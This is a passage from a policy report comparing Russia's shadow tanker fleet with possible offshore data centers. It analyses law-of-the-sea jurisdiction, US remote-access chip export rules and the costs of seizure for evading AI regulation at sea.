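A government that detains a tanker must find it a berth, guard it, provide services on board and prevent a spill from a hull that may be poorly maintained. Belgium and France have recovered some of their expenses, according to PISM, but recovering them is difficult when the owner is an anonymous company. Boarding can also require a large force. Britain used marines, several kinds of helicopter, a patrol aircraft and two warships to take the *Smyrtos*, and the warships then had to watch it at anchor.

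Failed cases add legal costs. When the Helsinki court dismissed the *Eagle S* charges, Finland became liable for €192,722 of the defendants' legal costs, although the successful appeal may change that. European forces also lack ships and personnel, which limits how often they can patrol shipping lanes and inspect tankers, according to Reuters. These shortages favor short checks like that of the *Soufia 1*, even though such checks accomplish less.

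At the Paris conference on December 4, 2026, France, Britain and the other signatories of a joint statement agreed to "strengthen coordination to increase boarding, control, and inspection operations." The statement requires these operations to comply strictly with international law, so it gives navies no new power to stop validly registered tankers. A preparatory note for the meeting also called for more pressure on flag states to remove suspect ships from their registries and for a response to frequent flag changes.

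Deutschlandfunk reported that the EU planned to penalize the captains of shadow tankers as well as companies that serve the fleet. A penalty could still apply after a captain moved to another ship. It might also make crews harder to recruit, although captains who do not plan to work or travel in Europe would have less reason to care.

The list of signatories in WSOC-TV's report doesn't include Sweden or Finland, which have both detained ships in the Baltic. Estonia signed, although it had stopped boarding ships in its own economic zone. Germany also signed, but its government had not yet agreed on when its forces should stop a shadow tanker in the Baltic.

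## Data centers at sea and the law that applies to them

A data center at sea might not be a ship, whereas nobody disputed that the tankers European navies boarded were ships. Some designs are old cargo ships full of computers, while others are platforms chained to the seabed, and the law of the sea treats ships and platforms differently. The difference matters little for most of the projects that companies had announced by the end of 2026, because they would be in a port or river, where the coastal state's law applies either way. It matters much more for the few that would operate farther out.

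### What exists and what companies are planning

A floating data center already operates at the Port of Stockton, on California's San Joaquin River. Nautilus Data Technologies built it on the *Eli M*, a 1969 barge, and had it towed to Stockton for permanent mooring, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nautilus's first floating data center finishes construction, California*. It went into service in 2021, and its computers can draw about 6.5 megawatts (MW) of electrical power. Nautilus later put it up for sale at $45 million, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nautilus puts Stockton floating barge data center up for sale at $45m*.

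The seller's listing, Showcase's *1002 Embarcadero*, describes the barge as "permanently affixed" and says Nautilus holds the site from the port and the California State Lands Commission. The US Coast Guard and the county sheriff patrol the water around it. An inspector could reach the barge about as easily as a warehouse on the riverbank.

A larger, 24 MW data center runs underwater off Shanghai, but no large floating one operates anywhere yet, according to Mediasat's *Samsung aims to build the world’s first large floating data center* (2026). Samsung Heavy Industries, a South Korean shipbuilder, may be the closest to building one. Samsung and Mousterian, a developer in Dallas, have nearly finished the basic design of a facility for a riverbank in Texas, according to PortNews' *Samsung Heavy targets world-first 100 MW floating data centre in Texas*. Samsung doesn't have the construction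 order yet, because Mousterian must first sign a lease with the prospective tenant, a large American cloud company.

Samsung's pilot floating data center would sit beside a gas-fired power station in Houston, according to TechRadar's *Samsung wants to bring a floating data center to Texas*. Texas has paused approvals of new grid connections while it reviews applications, and it is unclear whether regulators will treat a floating facility differently. Samsung had considered powering its design entirely from onboard fuel cells, solar panels and wind turbines. It instead chose a barge near shore that draws power from the land grid, according to Clubic's *Samsung Heavy Industries dévoile un data center flottant révolutionnaire*.

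Mitsui O.S.K. Lines (MOL), a Japanese shipping company, has two plans to convert used ships into data centers. The first is with Kinetics, which belongs to Karpowership, a Turkish operator of floating power plants. One of these plants could power the data center from alongside, but SWZ Maritime's *Kinetics and MOL to develop floating data centre platform* (2025) also lists land grids, solar farms and offshore wind as options. The partners hoped to start in 2027 if their feasibility studies succeeded.

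MOL's March 2026 agreement with Hitachi is also at the feasibility study stage. It aims for 2027 or later, mainly in Japan, Malaysia and the United States, according to the Air Freight News report *MOL and Hitachi launch initiative to convert used ships* (2026). Maruccia, in *Hitachi and MOL plan to turn retired ships into floating data centers*, takes the announcement to mean that these ships would stay moored in port and reach their customers through connections on land. A converted car carrier could offer about 54,000 square meters of floor space, comparable to Japan's largest data centers on land.

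Seatrium, an engineering company in Singapore, has designed a barge without engines that would be moored at a jetty. It would generate its own power, according to the trade magazine Offshore.

The American start-up Aikido Technologies would go farther out. It wants to put computers inside the legs of floating wind turbines chained and anchored to the seabed, according to Tom's Hardware's *US startup plans to build data centers inside ocean-based wind turbines*. It planned to launch a 100-kilowatt pilot off Norway by the end of 2026, and Opheim confirmed in *Aikido to Realize World-First AI-Wind Hybrid at METCentre* that a Norwegian test center would host it.

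Panthalassa, a start-up in Oregon, has the only advanced project meant for the open ocean. Its Ocean 3 is a steel buoy 170 feet (52 meters) long that turns wave motion into electricity, steers itself without an engine and sends its results by satellite. It was undergoing final checks in Washington State in late 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *A Wave-Powered Data Center Will Soon Be Bobbing Around in the Pacific Ocean*. Ocean 3 generates about 30 kilowatts, enough for roughly two dozen high-end accelerators. The next version, planned for 2027, would generate about 200 kilowatts, and one of Samsung's units would have 250 times that capacity.

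| Project | Capacity | Where it would lie | Power and data | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nautilus (built) | 6.5 MW | River port in California | Fiber-optic link to shore | Data Center Dynamics; Converge Digest's *Nautilus Floating Data Center connected via fiber* |
| Samsung and Mousterian | Two units of 50 MW | Riverbank in Texas | Land grid | PortNews |
| MOL and Kinetics | 20–73 MW | Site not chosen | Floating power plant or other sources; cables to land | TechRadar's *Remember the doomed AI nation ship?* |
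| MOL and Hitachi | Not set | Ports | Data connections on land | Maruccia |
| Seatrium | 30 MW | Jetty | Own generators | Offshore |
| Aikido | 10–12 MW per platform | Anchored offshore | Wind, batteries and part-time grid link | Aikido Technologies' *Aikido Launches Offshore Datacenter Technology to Deploy GW-scale, Sovereign AI Compute* (2026) |
| Panthalassa's Ocean 3 | 0.03 MW | Northern Pacific, without an anchor | Waves; satellite | Hindustan Times |

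### What approval in principle certifies

Several of these companies advertise an "approval in principle" from a classification society, which is an opinion that an early design looks technically feasible. For Seatrium's barge, the French society Bureau Veritas reviewed the general layout, cooling water flow, marine systems, main safety questions and a preliminary stability calculation, according to its *Seatrium's Floating Data Center* (2026).

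A full design review comes after approval in principle. The American society ABS and Britain's Lloyd's Register had both given Samsung's 50 MW design approval in principle by April 2026, according to Samsung Heavy Industries' *SHI Seeks Entry into the U.S. Market with Floating Data Centers* (2026). ABS (2026) did not announce an agreement to check that design against its own rules and the IMO's regulations until August. On the same day, it gave approval in principle to a 200 MW version. Surveyors normally also inspect a vessel during construction before a society will class it.

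An approval in principle doesn't give a data center a nationality or a permit for its site, and it involves no check on who will use the computers. Even full classification wouldn't settle whether the data center is legally a ship, because the classification society ABS offers its services for floating, subsea and fixed data centers alike, according to its *Offshore Data Centers*.

### The BlueSea Frontier

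In 2023, around the time President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI, an American outfit called Del Complex announced the BlueSea Frontier Compute Cluster, a barge with 10,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators, worth $500 million. It promised customers an escape from AI regulation. According to TechRadar's *The first AI nation?*, Del Complex claimed that each barge "operates as its own sovereign nation state deep in international waters."

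Del Complex cited the Convention on the Law of the Sea and the Montevideo Convention, a 1933 treaty among countries in the Americas. That treaty defines a state as having a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. Del Complex counted the barge's staff and guards as the population and the barge itself as the territory.

The law of the sea doesn't support the claim that a platform at sea can be a sovereign state. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea has no procedure for recognizing states. Under Article 60, artificial islands and installations don't have the status of islands, so they have no territorial sea of their own, and Article 89 bars claims of sovereignty over the high seas. In 1978 the administrative court in Cologne considered a similar claim about Sealand, a wartime fort off the English coast whose occupants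 had declared it independent. The court held that a man-made platform isn't territory, and no government has recognized Sealand. From 2000, HavenCo hosted computers on the fort for customers who wanted to avoid other countries' laws, but the business failed within a decade.

A barge that relied on such a claim would be worse off than one with a flag of convenience. If no state had registered it, foreign navies could treat it as a ship without nationality and board it.

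Del Complex probably never had a barge. It appears to have been a fictional company created as an art project by the American artist Sterling Crispin. TechRadar's first article names no shipyard, vessel or customer, although a later one called the project a "failed attempt." The announced solar power wasn't plausible either, because 10,000 H100s draw about 7 MW at full load, while panels covering the entire deck of a supertanker would produce perhaps 4 MW at noon.

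### Ship or installation

A data center at sea would have to fit into one of the categories the Convention recognizes. A ship has a nationality and carries its flag state's law with it, while an installation is subject mainly to the law of the place where it stands. The Convention defines neither word, and other treaties define "ship" differently. MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, counts fixed and floating platforms as ships. A 1988 treaty on violence at sea covers any craft "not permanently attached to the sea-bed." The failed 1986 treaty on ship registration covered only self-propelled vessels that carry goods or passengers, which would have excluded a ship used as a data center.

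The law is easiest to apply to platforms that stand on the seabed. When Greenpeace activists tried to climb the *Prirazlomnaya*, a Russian oil platform in the Arctic, Russia at first accused them of piracy, which requires an attack on a ship. In 2015, the arbitrators in the resulting dispute between the Netherlands and Russia noted that the *Prirazlomnaya* was a fixed platform and not a ship. BIC Magazine's *Kalypso Offshore plans offshore natural gas-to-AI infrastructure partnership* describes a proposal to install data centers on disused oil and gas platforms in the Gulf of Mexico, and the same reasoning would apply to those platforms.

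Floating drilling rigs are harder to classify, because they move between sites and many are registered like ships. The *Deepwater Horizon*, which exploded off Louisiana in 2010 and killed 11 people, flew the flag of the Marshall Islands. It had its own engines and used thrusters, not anchors, to stay over the well. American law still governed the drilling, and American authorities made the companies pay billions of dollars. The Marshall Islands held its own inquiry as flag state. The US Coast Guard's investigators criticized the country for leaving too much of the rig's safety supervision to classification societies.

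Floating oil-production units are probably the closest precedent for a data center on a converted ship that stays in one place. Many are former tankers that spend decades moored above an oil field, often under an open registry's flag, while the coastal state licenses and supervises the production. *Floating Data Centers*, an article by ABS executive Genco, also compares floating data centers with these units, but it covers their engineering, not their legal status. The legal comparison is imperfect because a coastal state's authority over an oil-production unit rests partly on its rights to the oil, and a data center takes nothing from the seabed.

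### The four articles

Panthalassa's buoy avoids permitting because it isn't anchored, according to Hindustan Times. That may be right on the high seas, but in another country's exclusive economic zone (EEZ) the buoy would be using wave energy that the coastal state has the right to control under Article 56. That right could affect Panthalassa even if its buoy is legally a ship.

Article 60 gives the coastal state the exclusive right to build, or to authorize and regulate, three kinds of structure in its zone:

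- artificial islands, whatever their purpose;
- installations and structures for the purposes in Article 56 "and other economic purposes"; and
- installations and structures that may interfere with the coastal state's rights in the zone.

A commercial data center has an economic purpose, so an anchored platform that sells computing needs the coastal state's permission even though it doesn't use the zone's resources. The coastal state has exclusive jurisdiction over the platform, including over customs, tax, safety and immigration law, and may declare a safety zone of up to 500 meters around it. Since the article covers "operation and use" as well as construction, the permit could probably include conditions on who may use the computers, though the Convention doesn't require the state to set any.

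Aikido Technologies advertises sites in "sovereign waters" within 200 miles of major computing centers. A coastal state is sovereign only out to 12 nautical miles, but the difference is small for an anchored platform because Article 60 gives the coastal state control over it throughout the EEZ. JPT's *Powering the Future* suggests that offshore projects could move faster than projects on land because they fall under different permitting regimes. This may be true, but the coastal state decides how quickly it issues permits.

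Governments disagree about whether structures without an economic purpose, such as a platform for military computing, need the coastal state's consent. When Brazil joined the Convention, it declared that every installation in a coastal state's zone needs that state's consent, whatever the purpose. Italy declared that the coastal state's right to authorize structures covers only the categories listed in Article 60.

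Article 80 applies the same rules to the continental shelf, the seabed where a coastal state has rights to resources. In some places the shelf extends beyond 200 nautical miles, so a platform could float on the high seas while anchored to a coastal state's shelf. The coastal state could claim authority over the platform under Article 80. The owner could reply that rights over the shelf concern seabed resources, which a data center doesn't use. The Convention doesn't clearly resolve this.

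Article 87 lets states build artificial islands and "other installations permitted under international law" beyond the shelf, as long as they have due regard for other states' use of the sea. It doesn't specify whose law applies on board. The Convention's rules on illegal broadcasting mention an installation's "State of registry," so its drafters assumed that a state could register one. Most of the ocean there is several kilometers deep, which makes anchoring a platform expensive. A vessel that drifts or steers itself, like Panthalassa's, is more practical, and it would probably count as a ship.

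The table combines these rules. "Installation" here means an anchored or fixed platform that sells computing.

| Location | Who has jurisdiction over a ship | Who has jurisdiction over an installation | What a flag of convenience would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port, river or other internal waters | The coastal state; the flag state keeps its duties for safety and crew | The coastal state | Little: some ship certificates and employment rules |
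| Territorial sea, to 12 nautical miles | The coastal state, with limits while the ship is in innocent passage | The coastal state | Little, because a ship moored there for business isn't in passage |
| Exclusive economic zone, to 200 nautical miles | The flag state while the ship is sailing; the coastal state for pollution and resources | The coastal state, exclusively | A great deal for a sailing ship, little for an installation |
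| Continental shelf beyond 200 nautical miles | The flag state | The coastal state under Article 80, though its reach is disputed | A great deal for a ship, possibly little for an installation |
| High seas beyond any shelf | The flag state | Probably the state that registers it | Almost everything, since the owner chooses the governing law |

### A ship that stays moored for years

Suppose an owner fills an old car carrier with accelerators, registers it in an open registry and anchors it 50 nautical miles off a foreign coast, where it sells computing for five years. Its engines still work, and it could leave within a day. The coastal state has little say over the business if the vessel is a ship, but the owner needed a permit before starting if it is an installation. The Convention doesn't set a number of days after which a ship becomes an installation.

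The owner's lawyers would argue that the vessel was built as a ship, that a state has registered it as one, and that it can still sail. They could cite the *Slops*, a former tanker that treated oily waste at anchor off Piraeus in Greece. Its owner had removed the propeller, and it had stayed in one place for about five years when it exploded and spilled oil in 2000. The international fund that compensates victims of oil spills refused to pay because it didn't consider the *Slops* a ship. In 2006 Greece's Supreme Court disagreed, partly because a tug could still move it. But the court was interpreting a treaty on oil pollution, where a broad definition of a ship protects victims, while an equally broad definition in the law of the sea would protect the data center's owner from regulation.

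The coastal state's lawyers would look at what the vessel does. A ship that spends five years in one place to run a business isn't navigating in any ordinary sense. The United States regulated the *Deepwater Horizon* while it drilled, even though the rig was registered abroad and could move. If working engines exempted a vessel from Article 60, any owner could escape the coastal state's authority by choosing an old ship instead of a barge.

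American courts have used a test that falls between these positions. In *Lozman v. City of Riviera Beach* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that a floating home wasn't a vessel, although tugs had moved it several times. The majority wrote that a reasonable observer wouldn't think it was designed to any practical degree to carry people or things over water. Under this test, a lightly converted car carrier might count as a vessel, but the Stockton barge might not, because its mooring is fixed. The Court was interpreting American statutes, so its decision doesn't bind other countries.

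Both labels may apply to the same vessel. It could remain a ship for its registration, mortgage and crew certificates while the coastal state regulates the business on board as an installation. Governments already treat many drilling rigs and oil-production units roughly this way. This seems the most likely outcome for a data center moored in an EEZ, because it follows existing practice and gives effect to the words "other economic purposes." No international court has ruled on the point. In 1991 Finland asked the International Court of Justice to decide whether drill ships and oil rigs had a right of passage through Denmark's Great Belt strait, but the two countries settled the case the following year.

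The coastal state's position is much weaker if the ship keeps moving. In the *Virginia G* case, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea allowed Guinea-Bissau to regulate the refueling of fishing boats in its zone because refueling supported the fishing. Computing on a passing ship has no connection to the zone's resources unless the ship draws power from the waves or wind. The owner could argue that the computers are part of the ship's lawful operation. The coastal state could reply that Article 58 protects navigation and related uses of the sea, and that selling computing isn't one of them. If the Convention assigns the activity to neither side, Article 59 provides only that governments should resolve the conflict "on the basis of equity" and in light of all the circumstances.

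## Whether a data center at sea could use the same gaps

A ship full of computers on the high seas is subject to its flag state's law and, for most purposes, to no other country's. An owner who chose a lenient flag could therefore escape AI rules that depend on a data center's location. But many AI rules depend on other things, such as who developed a model or who designed the chips, and a lenient flag would be much less help in avoiding those.

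### What AI rules attach to

Governments can regulate AI through the companies that develop it, the markets where those companies sell it, or the places where the computers stand. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, describes the last of these, authority over territory, as the most enforceable and the only one that every state has. Governments can also control the chips, because a few countries dominate their design and manufacture.

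Like planning permission and grid connections, the rules on what data centers must report depend on location. Norway requires data center operators to register with the government and report basic details of their capabilities and workloads. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose their power use and imports of GPUs, the most common kind of accelerator, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that countries could go further and require an audit of a developer's algorithms and data before training begins.

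None of this would apply to a Liberian-flagged ship in the middle of the Atlantic unless Liberia adopted similar rules, and it has probably had little reason to. When Lehdonvirta and colleagues surveyed six leading cloud companies in October 2023, they found GPUs for rent in only 30 countries, which did not include Liberia, Panama or the Marshall Islands. In port, or at anchor off a foreign coast, the ship would mostly come under the coastal state's rules anyway.

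Laws on AI developers, by contrast, can apply wherever the computers are. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for companies that develop the most advanced models. California's applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a San Francisco company would have the same duties if it trained the model on a ship. It could try to avoid them by moving abroad, but it wouldn't need a ship to do that. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer AI models in the EU, even if they trained the models elsewhere.

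| What the rule attaches to | Examples | What a flag of convenience would change on the high seas |
|---|---|---|
| Place of the data center | Planning and power permits; Norway's register; Malaysia's planned disclosures | Almost everything, since only the flag state's rules remain |
| Developer | California, New York and Illinois laws | Nothing, if the developer stays where it is |
| Market | EU AI Act | Nothing, if the developer still sells there |
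| Chips | US export controls | Little in law, but inspections become harder |

Rules for data centers don't have to depend on location, because international law lets a state regulate its own citizens and companies abroad under the nationality principle. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) estimated how far the United States could use this principle. They collected public information on 775 existing and planned data center projects in 123 countries outside the US. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but these accounted for 48 percent of the investment.

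The researchers combined this with an outside estimate that 54 percent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If investment is a fair guide to capacity, the US government has a legal claim over about 76 percent of the total (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48). This figure is rough because the data end in 2024 and probably leave out many Chinese projects, and because the researchers couldn't identify an operator for 36 percent of the investment. Turning that claim into control depends on whether the company and the host country cooperate.

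At sea, a flag of convenience would replace the host country's authority but not that of the operator's home country. Panthalassa, the Oregon company with the wave-powered buoy, would still be an American company if it registered the buoy in Panama. To benefit much from the flag, an owner would need an operator, developer and customers all outside the countries with strict rules. The shadow fleet avoids Western sanctions in much the same way.

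### How chip controls apply at sea

Avoiding American chips would be harder than avoiding American operators. Richardson and colleagues found US-designed GPUs in every AI project for which they had chip information.

The United States already required licenses to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). It also required licenses to send them to companies headquartered in China and other restricted countries, wherever the chips were going. The law was less clear on whether such a company could rent the same chips in someone else's data center. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, has restricted such rentals since November 19, 2026.

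Under the rule, a supplier needs a license if it knows the chips will go to a data center that provides a large amount of computing to companies from restricted countries. The restricted countries are Macau and those under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rule covers data centers "wherever located," so it makes no exception for ships.

A "large amount" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of the chips' combined computing power. That equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited by The Vanguard USA. They would draw about half a megawatt, so the Stockton barge could exceed the limit using a small part of its 6.5 MW. One of Panthalassa's buoys, with roughly two dozen accelerators, would be far below the limit. But Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting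 GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule adds together data centers that share their work over a network. A little over 30 linked buoys could therefore exceed the limit.

The rule still applies after delivery. If a ship's owner installs accelerators for European customers and later rents them to a Chinese company, the new use can require a US license even though the chips haven't moved. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the license requirement falls on the data center's owner or operator, among others, and neither has to be American.

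BIS also extended its license requirement for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it sees a high risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. American companies are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists a license requirement for the United Arab Emirates too, with an exception for preapproved companies. Several of these countries have large ports or shipyards where an owner might want to fit out a data center.

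Registering the ship elsewhere wouldn't avoid these licenses. The US regulations published on eCFR allow an unlicensed shipment to a foreign ship in port only if the same goods could be sent without a license to the country where the ship is, its country of registry, and the country that controls or charters it. If a Chinese-controlled ship in Singapore flew a Liberian flag, the shipment would still have to meet the rules for Singapore and China.

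Shipments to a facility in international waters also count as exports. If the shipment needs no license, the exporter reports the destination as the nationality of whoever takes control of the goods, according to the U.S. Census Bureau.

The chip rule shares one weakness with ship registration. It depends on where a customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters, and shell companies can hide this just as they hide a tanker's beneficial owner. BIS has been stricter about this than the governments behind the oil price cap, which generally lets a shipowner rely in good faith on a trader's word. BIS expects a chip supplier to keep records of the data center's checks on its customers. If the data center won't provide the information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).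 A convincing false record might still go undetected.

A foreign flag doesn't exempt a data center's owner from the chip controls, but it makes violations harder to discover. A country that hosts a data center on land can send in an inspector. On the high seas, American officials would need the flag state's consent to board a properly registered foreign ship for this purpose.

The controls on renting may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to say its regulations did not cover computing services, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. BIS had also supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently thinking it needed one. If a court struck down the new limits on renting, the older limits on shipping chips would remain.

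### What a data center would share with a tanker

A shadow tanker is fairly easy to replace. Odessa Journal reported that sanctions had driven more than 20 percent of tankers out of the Russian oil trade, but that Russia had brought in over 40 more in a year.

Using a cheap old hull would save a data center's owner little money. Chin, Zhang and Venkateshkumar (2026), in *Computing at Sea*, estimate that a purpose-built offshore platform costs $15 million to $25 million for every 10 MW of capacity. Ten thousand accelerators would draw about 7 MW and, at an assumed $50,000 each including servers and networking, cost $500 million. The platform would add only 2 to 4 percent to that cost. An owner who lost the vessel would have to obtain thousands of replacement accelerators, probably under license.

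Oil is useful to smugglers because one barrel is much like another, so a refinery can take the next cargo from a different tanker. A trained model is even easier to pass on because it is a set of files, and a buyer may have no way to tell where it was trained. A customer whose data center is seized can also continue from a saved copy, but only if it finds enough suitable accelerators elsewhere.

The shadow fleet's oil has willing buyers. China took 36 percent of it in June 2026 and India took 18 percent, while 40 percent had no known destination (Kravtsev, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026, *Chinese and Russian ship managers handled 56% of shadow fleet exports*). Restricted computing is in demand too, or BIS would have had little reason to write its new rule. But computing can be delivered without ships, while Russia needs them to get most of its oil to these buyers.

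A Chinese company can rent from a data center on land in a lenient country, with a power grid and repair staff nearby. It may also be able to get some chips at home. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China. A data center at sea would become attractive to such customers mainly if they lost these options.

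Shadow tankers also benefit from constant movement, which takes them in and out of different countries' jurisdiction and makes them harder to follow. A moored data center stays in one place, where satellites can photograph it, and within 200 nautical miles of a coast it probably needs the coastal country's permission. A data center ship could keep moving, but it would have to power its computers at sea. Running 10 MW of computers on diesel would burn around 50 tonnes of fuel a day, in addition to the fuel for moving the ship, so it would depend on regular deliveries.

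Its network link could also expose it. A cable comes ashore in a country whose government can disconnect it, and a satellite company needs government licenses. This matters most for a data center that serves customers all day, since training a model can tolerate a slow link. In Project Natick, Microsoft's test of a data center on the seabed off Scotland, a single capsule had 27.6 petabytes of storage, far more than the text used to train a language model requires. A crew could load the data in port and bring the finished model back by boat.

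A data center has even less reason than a tanker to enter port, as long as its equipment rarely needs repair. The Natick capsule ran for 26 months without maintenance, and Chin and colleagues report that its servers failed at about one-eighth the rate of those on land. But Microsoft had sealed the capsule and filled it with nitrogen, whereas a converted ship would expose its equipment to salt air and waves. The capsule also held ordinary cloud servers, and a dense cluster of accelerators may break down more often. Repair crews would have to come by boat in good weather, and replacement accelerators would be subject to the same export controls as the originals.

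The shadow fleet also has government backing. When some registries became stricter in 2026, Russian operators handled more of the shipping. *Russia tanker operators step in as others in non-G7 fleet retreat* (Lin, 2026) reports that they loaded 18.7 million barrels at Russian ports in June, up from 16.1 million in May.

Russia's support has limits, as the American seizure of the *Marinera* showed. A government could protect a data center at sea in similar ways, but it would have less reason to build one there, because it can put computers on its own land, where a foreign navy can't board them.

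### What an owner stands to lose

The tanker record gives a rough idea of how much the risk of seizure would cost a data center at sea. The calculation below is this report's own and assumes prices for the ship and the accelerators.

PISM counted 18 interventions in about 20 months, or 10.8 a year. In August 2026, about 150 shadow tankers were exporting Russian oil. If each intervention hit a different one of these ships, the yearly risk would be:

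(18 ÷ 20 × 12) ÷ 150 = 7.2 percent

If every intervention meant the total loss of the ship, the owner of a $40 million tanker would lose an average of $2.9 million a year. At the same rate, the owner of a vessel carrying $400 million of accelerators would lose an average of $29 million in the first year, not counting the hull. If the accelerators fell in value by $80 million a year, they would be worth $80 million after four years, and the expected loss would fall to about $6 million a year.

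The tanker owner can probably afford this. A mid-sized tanker carrying Russian oil earned about $14,000 a day more than the world average in August, by Lin's figures. At that rate, the extra income would be $5.1 million a year, well above the expected loss.

$400 million buys 8,000 accelerators at $50,000 each. If they ran all year, their owner would need to charge an extra 41 cents per accelerator-hour to cover the first year's risk. Also assuming that an accelerator on land rents for $3 an hour, the surcharge would be about 14 percent. A customer who couldn't legally rent elsewhere might well pay that.

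A month's detention would cost the tanker's owner about $2.6 million in lost earnings and the data center's owner about $17 million. The tanker's owner would lose more as a share of the vessel's value, 6.6 percent against 4.3 percent, but the tanker could return to much the same work when released. The data center's accelerators would lose nearly $7 million in value during that month. Running them for an extra month at the end of their life wouldn't make up for it, because newer chips would have pushed down the rent by then.

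The price of the accelerators doesn't determine whether the business is worthwhile, because an owner who invests ten times as much also expects to earn much more. The risk of seizure matters more, and it could be very different from 7.2 percent.

| Assumption | Yearly risk of total loss | Expected loss on a $40 million tanker | Expected first-year loss on $400 million of accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
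| 150 tankers, every intervention a total loss | 7.2% | $2.9 million | $29 million |
| 700 tankers, every intervention a total loss | 1.5% | $0.6 million | $6 million |
| 150 tankers, one intervention in ten a total loss | 0.7% | $0.3 million | $3 million |
| Governments single out the vessel | 50% | $20 million | $200 million |

The figure of 150 is typical of a single month. KSE Institute (2026) counted 178 loaded shadow tankers in December 2025 and 143 in February. With either count, the risk stays between 6 and 8 percent. But the whole fleet of at least 700 may be a better basis for a yearly rate, and most owners got their ships back, so the risk of losing a tanker for good is probably well below 7.2 percent.

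For a data center, the rate could be much lower still, because most of the boarded tankers were suspected of flying false flags. A ship with a genuine registration that stayed on the high seas would not give a foreign navy that reason to board. But tankers also benefit from their numbers, since navies have boarded only a few of them. If there were only one such data center and governments thought it dangerous, they could concentrate on it. The 50 percent in the table is a guess at the rate in that case.

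### Operators who might accept the cost

The comparison with tankers assumes an owner who wants to make money. Some operators might not need to, and others could limit their losses by keeping the venture small.

Seven hundred accelerators would cost about $35 million, slightly less than the tanker in the calculation. A vessel carrying them would also fall below the threshold in the new US rule, although the older controls on shipping chips would still apply. But 700 H100s running at 40 percent of their rated speed would perform a little under 10^25 operations a year, so they would need more than ten years to reach the 10^26 in California's law. They could train smaller models or run existing ones much sooner.

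An operator with no paying customers would be less affected by slow links and infrequent repairs. It could also wait out a long detention, provided it eventually got the equipment back.

A government could afford much larger losses. Russia had spent an estimated $8.5 billion on its tankers by mid-2024, more than 20 times the $400 million of accelerators in the calculation. A state-backed operator could also get a genuine flag from its own government, and perhaps a naval escort, but it would still need the accelerators. China could use its own, from companies such as Huawei, though it could run them more cheaply at home. A government might still choose the sea to hide its involvement, but an escort would reveal it, and an anonymous company could rent a building on land instead.

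## Which measures against shadow shipping would reach a data center at sea

Measures against shadow tankers work by cutting off something the tankers need, such as a port that will accept their oil or a registry that will give them a flag. A data center at sea would need some of the same things, though usually less often. It would also need chips, a communications link and customers, and some governments have much more power over these than over a small ship registry.

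The table assumes a private owner who wants to make money.

| Measure | What a tanker needs | What a data center at sea would need | Likely effect on the data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing the vessel | Ports and buyers willing to take its oil | Supply boats and an occasional repair yard | Weak |
| Listing the operator | Banks, brokers and cargo owners | Banks and regular customers | Strong |
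| Denying insurance | Proof of cover for oil spills | Cover for its own fuel, and for the equipment if a lender asks | Moderate |
| Denying classification | Safety certificates | Much the same certificates if it is a ship | Mostly delay |
| Refusing port entry | A port at each end of the voyage | A yard for fitting out and major repairs | Strong before it sails, weak afterwards |
| Pressing the registry to delete it | A nationality | A nationality, if it is on the high seas | Possibly strong |
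| Checking its flag at sea | Papers that survive a check | The same | Weak if the registration is genuine |

### Measures borrowed from the tanker campaign

Adding the vessel itself to a sanctions list would accomplish little. US listings hurt tankers largely because foreign ports and buyers became afraid to deal with them, and a data center has no cargo to unload. Officials might also have trouble identifying the vessel. Sanctions lists use a ship's IMO number, which a barge may not have because the numbering scheme generally leaves out vessels without engines.

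Putting the company that runs the computers on a sanctions list would hurt more. A tanker can deliver a cargo to a refinery and never return, while a data center bills the same customers every month. If banks stop handling those payments, most of the income stops at once. The owner could move the contracts to a new shell company, as tanker owners do, but customers would then have to trust a company with no history with their data.

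Insurance would matter mainly for financing, because few private owners could pay for $400 million of accelerators in cash, and a lender would want them insured. An owner with the cash could go without insurance. If a classification society refused to class the vessel, the owner would probably just turn to a Chinese or Russian society, unless the registry refused to recognize that society.

A port ban comes too late once a vessel is at sea, but installing thousands of accelerators, with their power and cooling equipment, would probably take months at a quay. During that time the vessel is in the port state's internal waters, where officials can board it and check the chips' export licenses. After it leaves, the port state can still stop boats from loading supplies for it.

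The effect of deletion from the register is harder to judge. A registry earns modest fees from one vessel, so it would have little reason to resist a US request to delete it. The vessel would also be easy to find, and if moored on the high seas, it couldn't leave while its owner looked for another flag. But expelled tankers often find a new registry within days, and an owner with this much at stake would probably arrange one in advance. If the vessel is anchored in a foreign exclusive economic zone, the coastal state probably has authority over it anyway, so losing the flag would matter less.

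Governments could instead ask the registry for permission to board. The United States already has agreements with Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands that set up a quick way to request this permission when a ship is suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction. A similar agreement on restricted chips would cover properly registered ships, unlike the right to check a doubtful flag, but it would bind only the registries that signed it.

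### Levers that tankers lack

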